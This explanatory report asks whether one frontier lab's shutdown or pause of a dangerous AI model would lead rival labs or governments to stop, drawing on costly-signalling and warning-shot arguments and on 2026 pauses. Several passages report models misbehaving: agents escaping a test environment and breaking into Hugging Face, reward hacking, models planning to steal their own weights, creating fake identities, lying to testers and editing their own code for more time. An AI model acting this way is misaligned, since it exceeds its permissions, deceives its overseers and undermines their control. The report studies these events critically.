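# Would one lab's shutdown of a dangerous AI model lead rivals or governments to stop?

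## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and there are several others in the United States and China. Any of them can withdraw one of its own models, or stop developing it, if it concludes that the model is dangerous. It is much less clear what would happen at the other labs. They might stop too, or governments might make them stop. They might instead finish a comparable model a few months later, in which case the first lab's decision would have caused only a short delay.

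The question usually comes up in arguments about control. One person worries that an AI system could act against its makers' wishes, and another answers that people can simply switch it off. President Trump gave a version of this answer in 2026, saying that we "always have something to stop them" (quoted in Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

Much of the debate that follows is about how to switch a model off. A powerful model runs on many computers at once, so no single switch turns it off. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, uses the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. To turn it off, an engineer would have had to close ChatGPT, several separate services for programmers and any experimental copies inside the company, across data centres in many places, and then bring in Microsoft, which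 ran GPT-4 on its own systems. The site If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares against building superhuman AI. Its section *Can we just pull the plug?* adds that companies dislike turning off a source of revenue, and that a clever enough system would hide its plans until it had copies running elsewhere.

Suppose the switch works and the lab shuts down its model in time. Its rivals, meaning other labs in any country that could build a comparable model, are still building theirs. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, poses this objection as a question about who "we" are and how "we" would agree to unplug anything. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, Pacing the Frontier, which urged Washington to back an international way of slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure"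 keeps any one lab from slowing down by itself, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

An off-switch for one model is much narrower than one for the whole field. A witness before Canada's parliament, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, used "off-switch" in the broader sense, to mean the technical, institutional and legal capacity to restrict frontier development if governments want to. The witness added that the world does not yet have that capacity. The hope is that one lab, by publicly shutting down its own model, could bring about some of the restraint that a field-wide switch would.

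### What a lab can stop, and when

Building a frontier model starts with pretraining. The lab gathers an enormous body of text, code and other data and has the model predict it piece by piece, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. This can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. A lab can delay the start of a run or abandon it partway. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a delay, of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

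Labs then refine the model for particular kinds of work, a stage they call post-training. Gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, in a practice environment with software tools. A grader scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One known weakness of this method is that a model can learn to collect the reward in ways its trainers never intended, by cheating or by doing harm, as Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

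The model is already acting at this point, sometimes with a route to the internet, long before the public hears of it. A lab can stop all reinforcement learning, hold back its biggest run, or close the riskiest environments and leave the rest open. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release in the summer of 2026. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. Anthropic closed only its higher-risk environments, for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

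Testing overlaps with training. Staff and outside evaluators measure what a model can do, including whether it can break into computers, and the tests themselves can be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab can suspend such tests, but it learns less about the model while they are suspended. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models that summer and briefly suspended its in-house tests.

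Use inside the lab comes next, and outsiders easily overlook it. Employees use new models to write code and run experiments before customers have access. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. A lab can therefore keep a dangerous model from the public and still use it to build the next one. A lab can also stop internal use. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided job by job what could resume.

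The last stage is release. Withholding means finishing a model and not releasing it, or releasing it only to chosen users. Once a model is on sale, the lab still has a range of measures short of removing it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted them into five kinds:

- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering outputs
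- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down, which can mean taking it off the market or destroying it

All five depend on the lab controlling access to the model. If the lab has published the weights, anyone with a copy can run the model, and O'Brien and colleagues judged access restrictions in that case "largely unenforceable".

How much rivals can see also depends on the stage at which a lab stops. Customers notice within minutes when a popular model disappears, but a cancelled training run may leave no outward trace, even though it may set the lab back further in the race. Anthropic's summer pause became public only when the company described it on 1 September, by which time most of the training had resumed. A shutdown can therefore influence rivals or governments only if the lab announces it or cannot hide it.

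### An incident is not a shutdown

In this report, a shutdown is a lab's decision to take a model out of use, or to end its development, because the model is dangerous. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training, testing or release, and a halt is a stop with no date for resuming. An incident is misbehavior by a model, whether or not it harms anyone, that might prompt any of these responses.

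People often confuse an incident involving an AI model with a decision to shut the model down. Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, became notorious for threatening users and declaring love to a journalist. Microsoft restricted the chatbot but kept it running, so the case is poor evidence on whether rivals would follow a shutdown. Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay is a better test, because the company took it offline 16 hours after its release in 2016.

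A lab can also delay without an incident, as Amodei said Anthropic did in November. And a model can be taken offline even if its maker hasn't judged it too dangerous to run. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Customers lost access just as they would have if Anthropic had judged the models too dangerous, but the company was acting on a government order.

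A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm but that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. People may instead dismiss an incident. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, when companies found their models planning to steal their own weights, they explained each case away by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived to count.

### A scale for responses

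"The others reacted" can mean anything from issuing a press statement to closing a laboratory. Four steps are enough to sort the cases, for both governments and rivals.

| Response | A rival lab | A government |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Trains and releases as before | Restricts nothing, whatever officials say |
| Copying a safeguard | Adopts a similar protective measure and keeps building | Requires labs to adopt such a measure and lets them keep building |
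| Partial or temporary pause | Stops some work, or all of it for a time | Makes labs suspend a model, a release or a kind of training for a time |
| Halt | Stops with no date for resuming | Bans the work with no date for lifting the ban |

An agreement to share information counts as no change until it alters what a lab may do. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump made such an agreement on AI dangers with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, was a temporary pause imposed by a government. DW reported that the government lifted it about three weeks later.

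A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely, or smaller, while the work continues. Developers now combine safeguards across training, release and later monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so a rival has many to copy. After their 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both built systems that watch a model as it works and can interrupt it. Nolan called the two tools similar. That puts them on the second step, though similarity alone doesn't show that either company copied the other.

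At the top of the scale, a pause can be hard to distinguish from a halt. When OpenAI stopped training its latest models for a second time, in September 2026, it said it would resume once it had confidence in additional safeguards, but it gave no date. Read literally, that is a halt. But the company spoke from the start of resuming and said it expected to "hit pause" again, so the stop is better classed as a pause.

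How far up the scale a response has to go depends on what was wrong with the model. If the fault was a leaky test environment, rivals can fix it by copying the repair. If any model that capable would be dangerous, copying safeguards doesn't answer the objection about other labs, and a two-week pause does little to answer it.

### Following, or reacting to the same thing

The scale measures the size of a response, not its cause. Restraint has spread only if a rival or a government stopped or slowed because one lab did, and not for separate reasons. Two labs may stop within weeks of each other without one having followed the other. Around the time of the June order, for instance, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The timing alone would suggest that one rival had imitated the other in restricting access, when the common cause would be the US government.

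Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the labs that August to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who must all slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted one flaw in the comparison, that the labs had no formal agreement to slow. The comparison is still useful because drivers under a yellow flag slow down because they have all seen the flag, rather than to imitate the car in front.

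The causes of the summer pauses are hard to separate. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, which described its pause on 18 August, before Anthropic disclosed one on 1 September. But Anthropic's pause also came after incidents of its own, which it had disclosed in July. Days before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic had maintained that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some people in the industry credited the employees' petition instead, according to Nolan. The order of the announcements is weak evidence, because Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and may well have begun before OpenAI published anything.

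Better evidence would be a rival that had suffered no incident, was under no government order, and stopped anyway after learning of the shutdown. Its leaders' explanation would help, with some discount, since a company may prefer to say that it acted on principle. Amodei's statement about the November delay rules out an incident as the cause, but he presented the decision as Anthropic holding itself to a higher standard, which does not suggest that it was following a competitor. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. This does not show that restraint spread from Anthropic, because a lab can support rules for everyone and keep its own training on schedule. Government responses are also hard to interpret because an official who acts after a shutdown has usually heard about the incident too, and may have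 acted on the incident alone.

People hold three views about what a real shutdown would do. Some expect one lab's visible shutdown to lead rivals to stop, or governments to make them stop. Others expect rivals and governments to carry on much as before. Still others think the result depends on what the parties agreed beforehand, above all on whether they had arranged coordinated pausing and verification. Under coordinated pausing, all participating labs pause when one of them finds something dangerous. Verification is how outsiders check that a lab or a country has really stopped.

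## The case that one visible shutdown would spread

In June 2026 Michael Dickens, in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, proposed that any one of the frontier labs should close and announce that nobody knew how to make its technology safe. Dickens doubted the labs' common reply that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway, and argued that governments would find it hard to ignore a company giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars over safety. The other labs would also see that coordination might be possible. Dickens didn't expect the shutdown to produce a joint slowdown or good regulation by itself, and thought there was a minimal chance of any lab trying it. Dickens claimed only that closing would be better than racing ahead while doing a little safety research.

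Three and a half years earlier, Katja Grace had made a broader argument, about slowing the whole field rather than closing one lab, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She disputed the assumption that only a treaty binding everyone could get everyone to stop, which makes a lone shutdown look pointless. Her favourite counterexample was that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, with no agreement or enforcement, because almost nobody who understands what sand is wants to eat it. People also coordinate by copying those around them, which is why hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, and by shaming those who break a norm. She listed valuable technologies that caution has slowed or stopped, including human cloning, geoengineering, some early recombinant DNA experiments and strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines for about three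 decades, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Grace also questioned whether AI development is an arms race at all. In an arms race, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. If building would almost certainly kill everyone, neither side gains by it. With even odds of disaster, in her simple model, each side does best to build if the other builds and to hold off if the other holds off. A rival facing those odds has a strong interest in knowing whether a competitor has stopped.

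These arguments describe four ways restraint could spread. A rival might learn something about its own models, or come to believe a warning it had discounted. Its employees might gain a new argument for restraint, or officials might step in. These routes depend on different assumptions, so one can fail while another works.

### Learning from another lab's defect

Frontier labs train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one company's model is some evidence of a fault in the others'. Events in the summer of 2026 support this. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their models' misconduct. According to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026), Meta and Anthropic had each reported models getting out of closed test environments in ways that resembled the OpenAI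 case. OpenAI wrote that keeping increasingly capable systems aligned, or behaving as people intend, is a challenge for "the whole field".

A rival could learn about a fault from an incident report alone. A shutdown would also show that the first lab didn't find a repair it trusted, even though it stood to lose a great deal of money without one. A rival that uses similar methods then has reason to doubt its own repairs, and self-interest is enough reason to act on that doubt. Grace thought that if AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for each builder individually, the coordination required might be "as simple as distribution of good information".

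For one lab's shutdown to persuade a rival to stop, the first lab has to publish what it found in enough detail for the rival's engineers to look for the same thing. The rival's leaders also have to be unwilling to run the risk once they understand it. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would bring a decent slowdown, but said she didn't have much evidence for this.

A shutdown might not spread, because rivals may conclude that the first lab was incompetent. Anthropic took a mild version of this position in August 2026, when it claimed that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A commenter on Dickens's post imagined a more cynical version. In this scenario, a competing chief executive announces the day after the shutdown that AI has become so powerful that a rival has closed, that the executive's own firm has a new safety technique, and that investors should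 hurry.

Evidence from outside the labs makes this excuse harder to use. Axios reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Both companies' models were involved, so one company's carelessness can't explain all of the actions. But only two of the 19 involved an OpenAI model, so someone at OpenAI who wanted to believe the problem was mainly Anthropic's could have found some support in the results.

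Another problem remains even with better evidence. When labs find the same fault in their own tests, as several did that summer, they learn little from another lab's shutdown. They would learn most if the first lab were well ahead and had seen something they had not yet reached. But they could then reply that their weaker models were still safe, which might be true for a few months.

### Why lost revenue is more convincing than a warning

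Labs have been warning about their own technology for years. Game theorists call statements like these cheap talk, because a speaker can make them just as easily without believing them. A lab will say its models are dangerous if it is alarmed, but also if it wants customers to think the models are powerful or hopes for regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. Listeners therefore can't tell from the warning alone whether the lab is alarmed.

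Listeners also compare the companies' warnings with their actions. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits.

Giving up revenue is different because an insincere lab would be much less willing to do it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this idea to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or fails to follow through, and they distinguished four kinds of cost. A lab that stops could incur any of them:

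- Sunk costs are built in from the start. A lab that destroys a finished model has lost what it spent on training it.
- Instalment costs fall due later. A lab that keeps a model off the market loses sales for as long as it does so. Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety, as Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations.
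- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise not to resume training until outside testers agree.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. The cost of a short pause is partly of this kind, because the lab may be able to make up the lost time.

The pauses of 2026 were weaker signals than the one Dickens had in mind, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up its main source of income. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, but work on products for customers continued. Fortune (2026) reported in August that experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, which is little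 for a company of OpenAI's size. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks came with another sacrifice, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

Even an expensive gesture can look like marketing. The Next Web compiled a timeline of six months in which Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, called for a coordinated slowdown, released the model anyway and filed to go public. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* addressed the cynics' question of why the company released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (seeking rules that would favour itself).

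These suspicions apply much less to a company that closes than to one that issues a warning and then makes a sale, because a closed company would have nothing left to advertise. But closing invites another suspicion. One commenter told Dickens that many people would say the company was making excuses because it knew it couldn't win the race. The signal would therefore be most believable from a lab that was clearly winning, which would also have the most to lose by closing.

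Observers must also be able to see that the lab has really given something up. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the problems of signalling good intentions, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without taking the action behind it. A lab would struggle to fake withdrawing a popular product because its customers would notice, but it could much more easily announce a training pause and secretly keep training.

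Even a real sacrifice may not reassure a rival about what a lab will do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studied how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It found that a sacrifice works badly as a signal when the eventual gain is enormous, because an aggressive actor would accept the loss, wait, and break its word later. Intentions can also change, for instance when new people take charge. A rival lab could reason the same way about a six-week delay, which is a sacrifice now but doesn't bind the current chief executive later, or the next one.

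A permanent closure avoids most of that problem, but it also ends the lab's safety research. Dickens accepted this loss, arguing that the companies' safety research was doing little to reduce the danger of an AI takeover. Dickens also suggested that, instead of closing at once, a lab could spend its entire budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. That would keep the research going and still be very expensive.

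### Cover for people who already want to slow down

Many people at the frontier labs say they would like to go more slowly but competition prevents it. Dickens counted at least three AI companies that had said something similar. If a rival stopped, a director or researcher who wanted a pause could point to that company and would no longer be asking their own lab to go first.

This route assumes that such people exist and have some power. The 2026 petition is evidence that they do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signers. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the petition's wording. Willison (2026) quoted Pachocki as writing in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd"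 to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

Employees without a senior title have power because they can leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused, according to Axios. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people. After a shutdown at another lab, staff could ask their managers why they were continuing and threaten to leave if the answer was poor. Grace observed that a norm can persist even when few people accept the reasons for it, because the rest fear criticism for breaking it. A fairly small number of committed people in each lab might therefore be enough to sustain a norm of stopping.

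Helen Toner, a co-author of the CSET brief and a former member of OpenAI's board, saw OpenAI's August pause as a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. Axios reported that she argued on X that pacing is about labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and not about a fixed delay. Another lab's board could follow this advice just by deciding which standards its models must meet before training continues. It would not have to copy OpenAI's two-week pause or admit that its own models had the same fault. Toner was recommending an example, however, not predicting that competitors would follow it.

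An example that boards can easily copy is also likely to require little sacrifice. Almost any lab could manage a two-week pause, so doing it shows little about how worried the lab is. Closing the company would be much stronger evidence, but one person who replied to Dickens put the chance that a majority of the present board of OpenAI or Anthropic would vote for it at under 5 per cent. Other commenters looked for a middle option, such as continuing to sell existing models without training better ones. That would keep the lab's income for a time but give up its place at the frontier.

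However, insiders say they want a slowdown that binds everyone, and the petition did not ask any employer to stop alone. OpenAI's statement on the petition, which Mowshowitz reproduced, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". In the passage that Willison quoted, Pachocki also said that the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Someone who holds that view might decide that a careful rival's shutdown made their own work more urgent. Defenders of the cover argument can answer that a shutdown doesn't have to persuade such people, only sway a leadership that is already divided. Nobody outside the companies knows how divided their leaders are.

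### A reason and a moment for governments

Officials may be reluctant to restrict a profitable industry based on forecasts. A shutdown would give them a definite event to respond to, and the company reporting the danger would have no obvious interest in exaggerating it. Dickens put most weight on this effect, arguing that lawmakers who had ignored statements about extinction would pay attention when a company acted on one at its own expense.

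An online debate among people who work on AI safety helps explain why officials might need such an event. One participant suggested a model caught secretly copying its weights to another computer would be an adequate warning shot. Another replied that this would impress specialists, who know why it matters, but national security officials might conclude only that something odd had happened and the company had fixed it. This participant thought those officials would respond more to an AI that designed a new weapon of mass destruction or hacked into critical infrastructure. A third thought technical signs could also move officials, provided intelligence agencies had named the signs in advance and could later report that they had appeared.

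A shutdown could help officials take seriously the warning signs that only specialists understand. An official who can't judge whether copied weights are alarming can still infer that a company wouldn't give up a fortune over a minor fault. But the argument is weaker when there is little public evidence, because officials then have only the company's word and its losses to go on. One commenter on Dickens's post thought a shutdown would matter almost only if people could already see other, visceral signs of danger.

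The same reasoning extends to foreign governments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international slowdown. Under this proposal, if China were determined to race anyway, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China take the lead. Grace had pointed out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, China is well placed to propose that both slow down. She also thought governments didn't need a single global agreement, because countries with similar interests might adopt similar rules separately, and even clumsy rules tend to slow an industry.

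Critics expect officials and the press to read a shutdown differently. One commenter told Dickens that hundreds of experts have already signed warnings about extinction, and that these play a very minor part in public debate. The same commenter expected serious people to treat an expensive safety measure as a sign of madness, and the press to be outraged on behalf of investors. Others worried that if Anthropic shut down a model soon after its public fights with the White House, it might look like a company giving up under pressure, although one participant thought that waiting a couple of months would remove most of that impression.

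The best answer to these critics is that a shutdown's influence depends on how the lab carries it out. In a separate forum discussion of an imagined Anthropic pause, one critic argued that the announcement has failed if reporters are left asking why the company did it. Another participant proposed a more careful version, in which the lab first has outside evaluators check its evidence, then shows rivals that no known technique fixes the problem, and only then takes a draft policy to Congress. A lab that did this would be asking officials to act on the evidence, and its own losses would give them a reason to take that evidence seriously.

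## The case that rivals and governments would carry on

Sceptics doubt that rivals or officials would find a lab's evidence as alarming as the lab did. Most of their writing is about incidents, such as a chatbot threatening its users, which they argue people explain away. Very little covers a company giving up a product, so sceptics need at least one further claim to predict the response to a shutdown, such as that labs are so reluctant to stop their own models that they would hardly do so because of another lab's, or that governments are too afraid of losing to a foreign competitor to let restraint spread.

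### Why early failures look harmless

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, a 2024 essay about the public reaction to Bing Chat, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person can read a hostile transcript as an early sign of AI systems turning on their users while another reads it as a small bug, and the transcript alone doesn't settle who is right.

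People who doubt the danger often say they will worry once a model tries to deceive someone or spread on its own, and fails. Gwern argued that such a failure will probably look clumsy or even adorable, because if anything terrible happened, people would call it a disaster instead. He compared it to a small child punching an adult and threatening to kill them. Adults laugh because they know almost all children grow up to be decent people. Nobody has similar grounds for confidence about AI models, but people laugh at them anyway.

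The developer then patches the fault, and the public gets used to whatever remains. Gwern thought this had happened with Sydney, the hostile persona that Bing Chat sometimes adopted. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft, treated Sydney's threats as a bug to fix, but Gwern thought the patches had fixed nothing fundamental. People on the internet set the threats to music and made memes of them. By 2024 users could coax a similar character out of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Gwern expected them to shrug, since the model's training data obviously included web pages about Sydney.

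Gwern compared these episodes to near misses. After a near miss, people may decide that they were lucky and need to change something, or that the danger was exaggerated because nothing happened. Several times during the Cold War, commanders ordered nuclear attacks or nearly did. Some people find that history frightening, and others take it as proof that the two sides were never going to fight a nuclear war.

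The complacent reading encourages people to take more risks, a process called the normalisation of deviance. Suppose workers at a steel plant skip an inspection and nothing explodes. They have saved time, so they skip it again, and within a year nobody remembers that it was compulsory. A serious accident usually requires several faults at once, so each fault can persist for a long time without doing harm. When the plant does explode, investigators find many warnings that everyone had learned to ignore.

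But those lists are weaker evidence than they look, because investigators write them only about plants that exploded. If a manager takes a near miss seriously and restores the inspection, there is no explosion and no report, so the reports can't show how often people respond well. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, If Anyone Builds It, 2025) gives an example of a good response. American aviation authorities investigate every plane crash exhaustively, and have kept fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. Aviation has investigators whose job is to find the cause, and regulators who can make airlines act on it.

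It is also hard to say what event would prove Gwern wrong. Gwern accused people who are waiting for a warning shot of circular reasoning, because they promise to be convinced only by whatever convinces them. A sceptic can make the same mistake. If a lab pauses after an incident, the sceptic can reply that the pause was too short to count or that the people who ordered it were already worried.

The prediction is testable only if the sceptic says beforehand what would count as a real response. One reasonable choice would be a lab stopping some of its own frontier training because of something its models did. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so developers don't always ignore such incidents. A weaker prediction is that they will make repairs, perhaps pause for a while, and then carry on. This fits what happened that summer, but a lasting halt at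 even one frontier lab would count against it.

Much of Gwern's argument doesn't apply to a shutdown. Nobody would find the withdrawal of a company's best-selling model adorable, and rivals couldn't say that nothing had happened. But they could still doubt the company's competence or motives.

### Alarms that come too early

In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give another explanation for why people ignore warnings. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who faced ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They think LaMDA probably wasn't conscious. They argue that the first person to raise an alarm is always the most easily alarmed, and does so before the technology justifies it, so other people are right to dismiss it. Years later the technology may justify the same alarm, but by then people have learned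 to regard it as silly.

Yudkowsky and Soares list several past alarms that they think drew little response. Bing Chat wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear access codes. OpenAI's o1 model and Anthropic's Claude lied to the researchers testing them. Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" tried to edit its own code to give itself more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that none of these systems was capable of major harm, and that nobody knows whether the models were being deceptive or acting out the role of a rogue AI. But people used to say that events like these would make the world take notice, and in August 2025 the two described the response as more or less "a collective shrug".

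Concern inside the labs grew as the incidents piled up, which suggests that the Lemoine effect is not strong everywhere. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because he saw the company as racing OpenAI to build systems that people might not be able to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, Axios reported.

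Coxon and Hubinger worked in AI, though, and could judge whether a new alarm was more serious than an old one. Officials mostly can't, so they may be more prone to the Lemoine effect. When several American chief executives called for a slowdown that September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A few weeks later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised AI "alarmism", though he conceded that safe development was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). These remarks are weak evidence for the effect, because governments with other reasons for wanting AI development to continue would talk the same way as people tired of false alarms.

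Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about verbal alarms and misbehaving models, but a shutdown could also come too early. If a cautious lab withdrew a model, its rivals released similar ones, and nothing terrible happened, the rivals would feel they had been right to carry on. The next lab to withdraw a model would then find it harder to persuade them. Such false alarms should be rare because a lab loses so much by shutting down a model, but it loses much less from a brief pause. If labs pause for two weeks every few months and then resume, their rivals may come to treat pauses as routine.

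### Blaming something else

People may draw the wrong lesson even from an incident that does serious harm. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They don't expect a superintelligence to make a clumsy mistake that gives people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive and learn from will therefore almost certainly involve a much weaker system, and the public may not connect it with superintelligence.

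Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. The labs might use the disaster as a reason to build faster. They might say that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they now had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its rules, the labs might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. The two admit that this may be too cynical, but frightening events have set off races before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States spent far more on science and education to catch up.

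Investigators may also take a long time to establish that an AI was responsible. One campaigner for an AI pause imagined a system that runs intensive-care machines and kills patients at many hospitals, each by a different method. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators identify the common cause, most of the public has lost interest.

Developers may have trouble learning from a failure even when they know their model caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Nobody designs the inner workings of an AI model, which emerge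 from training. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

This makes one lab's discovery less persuasive to another. A lab that hears only that a competitor's model behaved badly for unknown reasons has much less to check than an engineer who hears about a worn wire. The uncertainty could also give the rival more reason to worry, since it can't rule out the same fault in its own model. The reinforcement learning environments that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed in 2026 are a vaguer cause than a worn wire, but they do give other labs somewhere to look.

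Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as their main example of a disaster that failed to produce an obvious reform. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or virulent in the lab, and dangerous pathogens leaked from labs fairly regularly. COVID then killed millions of people, and experts could not agree on whether a lab leak had started it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that one had should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, especially since few scientists do them and, in the two writers' view, society has gained almost nothing from them. Yet they found that as of August 2025 the research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world. They suspected that the subject had become so political that a ban might be harder to achieve than before the pandemic.

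The comparison is discouraging because governments would have given up so little by banning these experiments, and they would have to give up far more to stop frontier AI. However, the dispute over where COVID came from gave officials a reason not to act, and the cause of an AI incident may be much clearer. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge in a note that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research with public money, which was a late and partial response. The pandemic also shows only how governments react to a disaster. Better evidence of how they react to a shutdown would come from a leading virology lab that had closed voluntarily and told other labs why.

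Yudkowsky and Soares accept that shocks can lead to drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it and used the attacks as their opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided people in governments around the world had prepared for it.

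This is a large concession, because it means governments that had prepared could act on a shock, and presumably on a shutdown too. But the Iraq example is hardly reassuring about what they would do. Officials who wanted to build AI faster could also have a plan ready, and a rival's withdrawal from the market would be a convenient time to carry it out.

### From the first lab to its rivals

*If Anyone Builds It* describes companies that repeatedly found alarming evidence about their own models, explained it away and kept the models online. A lab in that position has better evidence than anyone else, because its engineers can read the full records and repeat the test. If labs dismiss their own findings, a rival should find it even easier to dismiss another lab's. The rival sees only what the first lab chooses to publish, can say that its own model is different, and may gain customers if the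 first lab stops.

The rival may not see even that much, because labs may not report serious incidents publicly. In September 2026 OpenAI still had no formal policy for doing so, though it was working on one. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that this was "the big issue" and that OpenAI was not alone in it.

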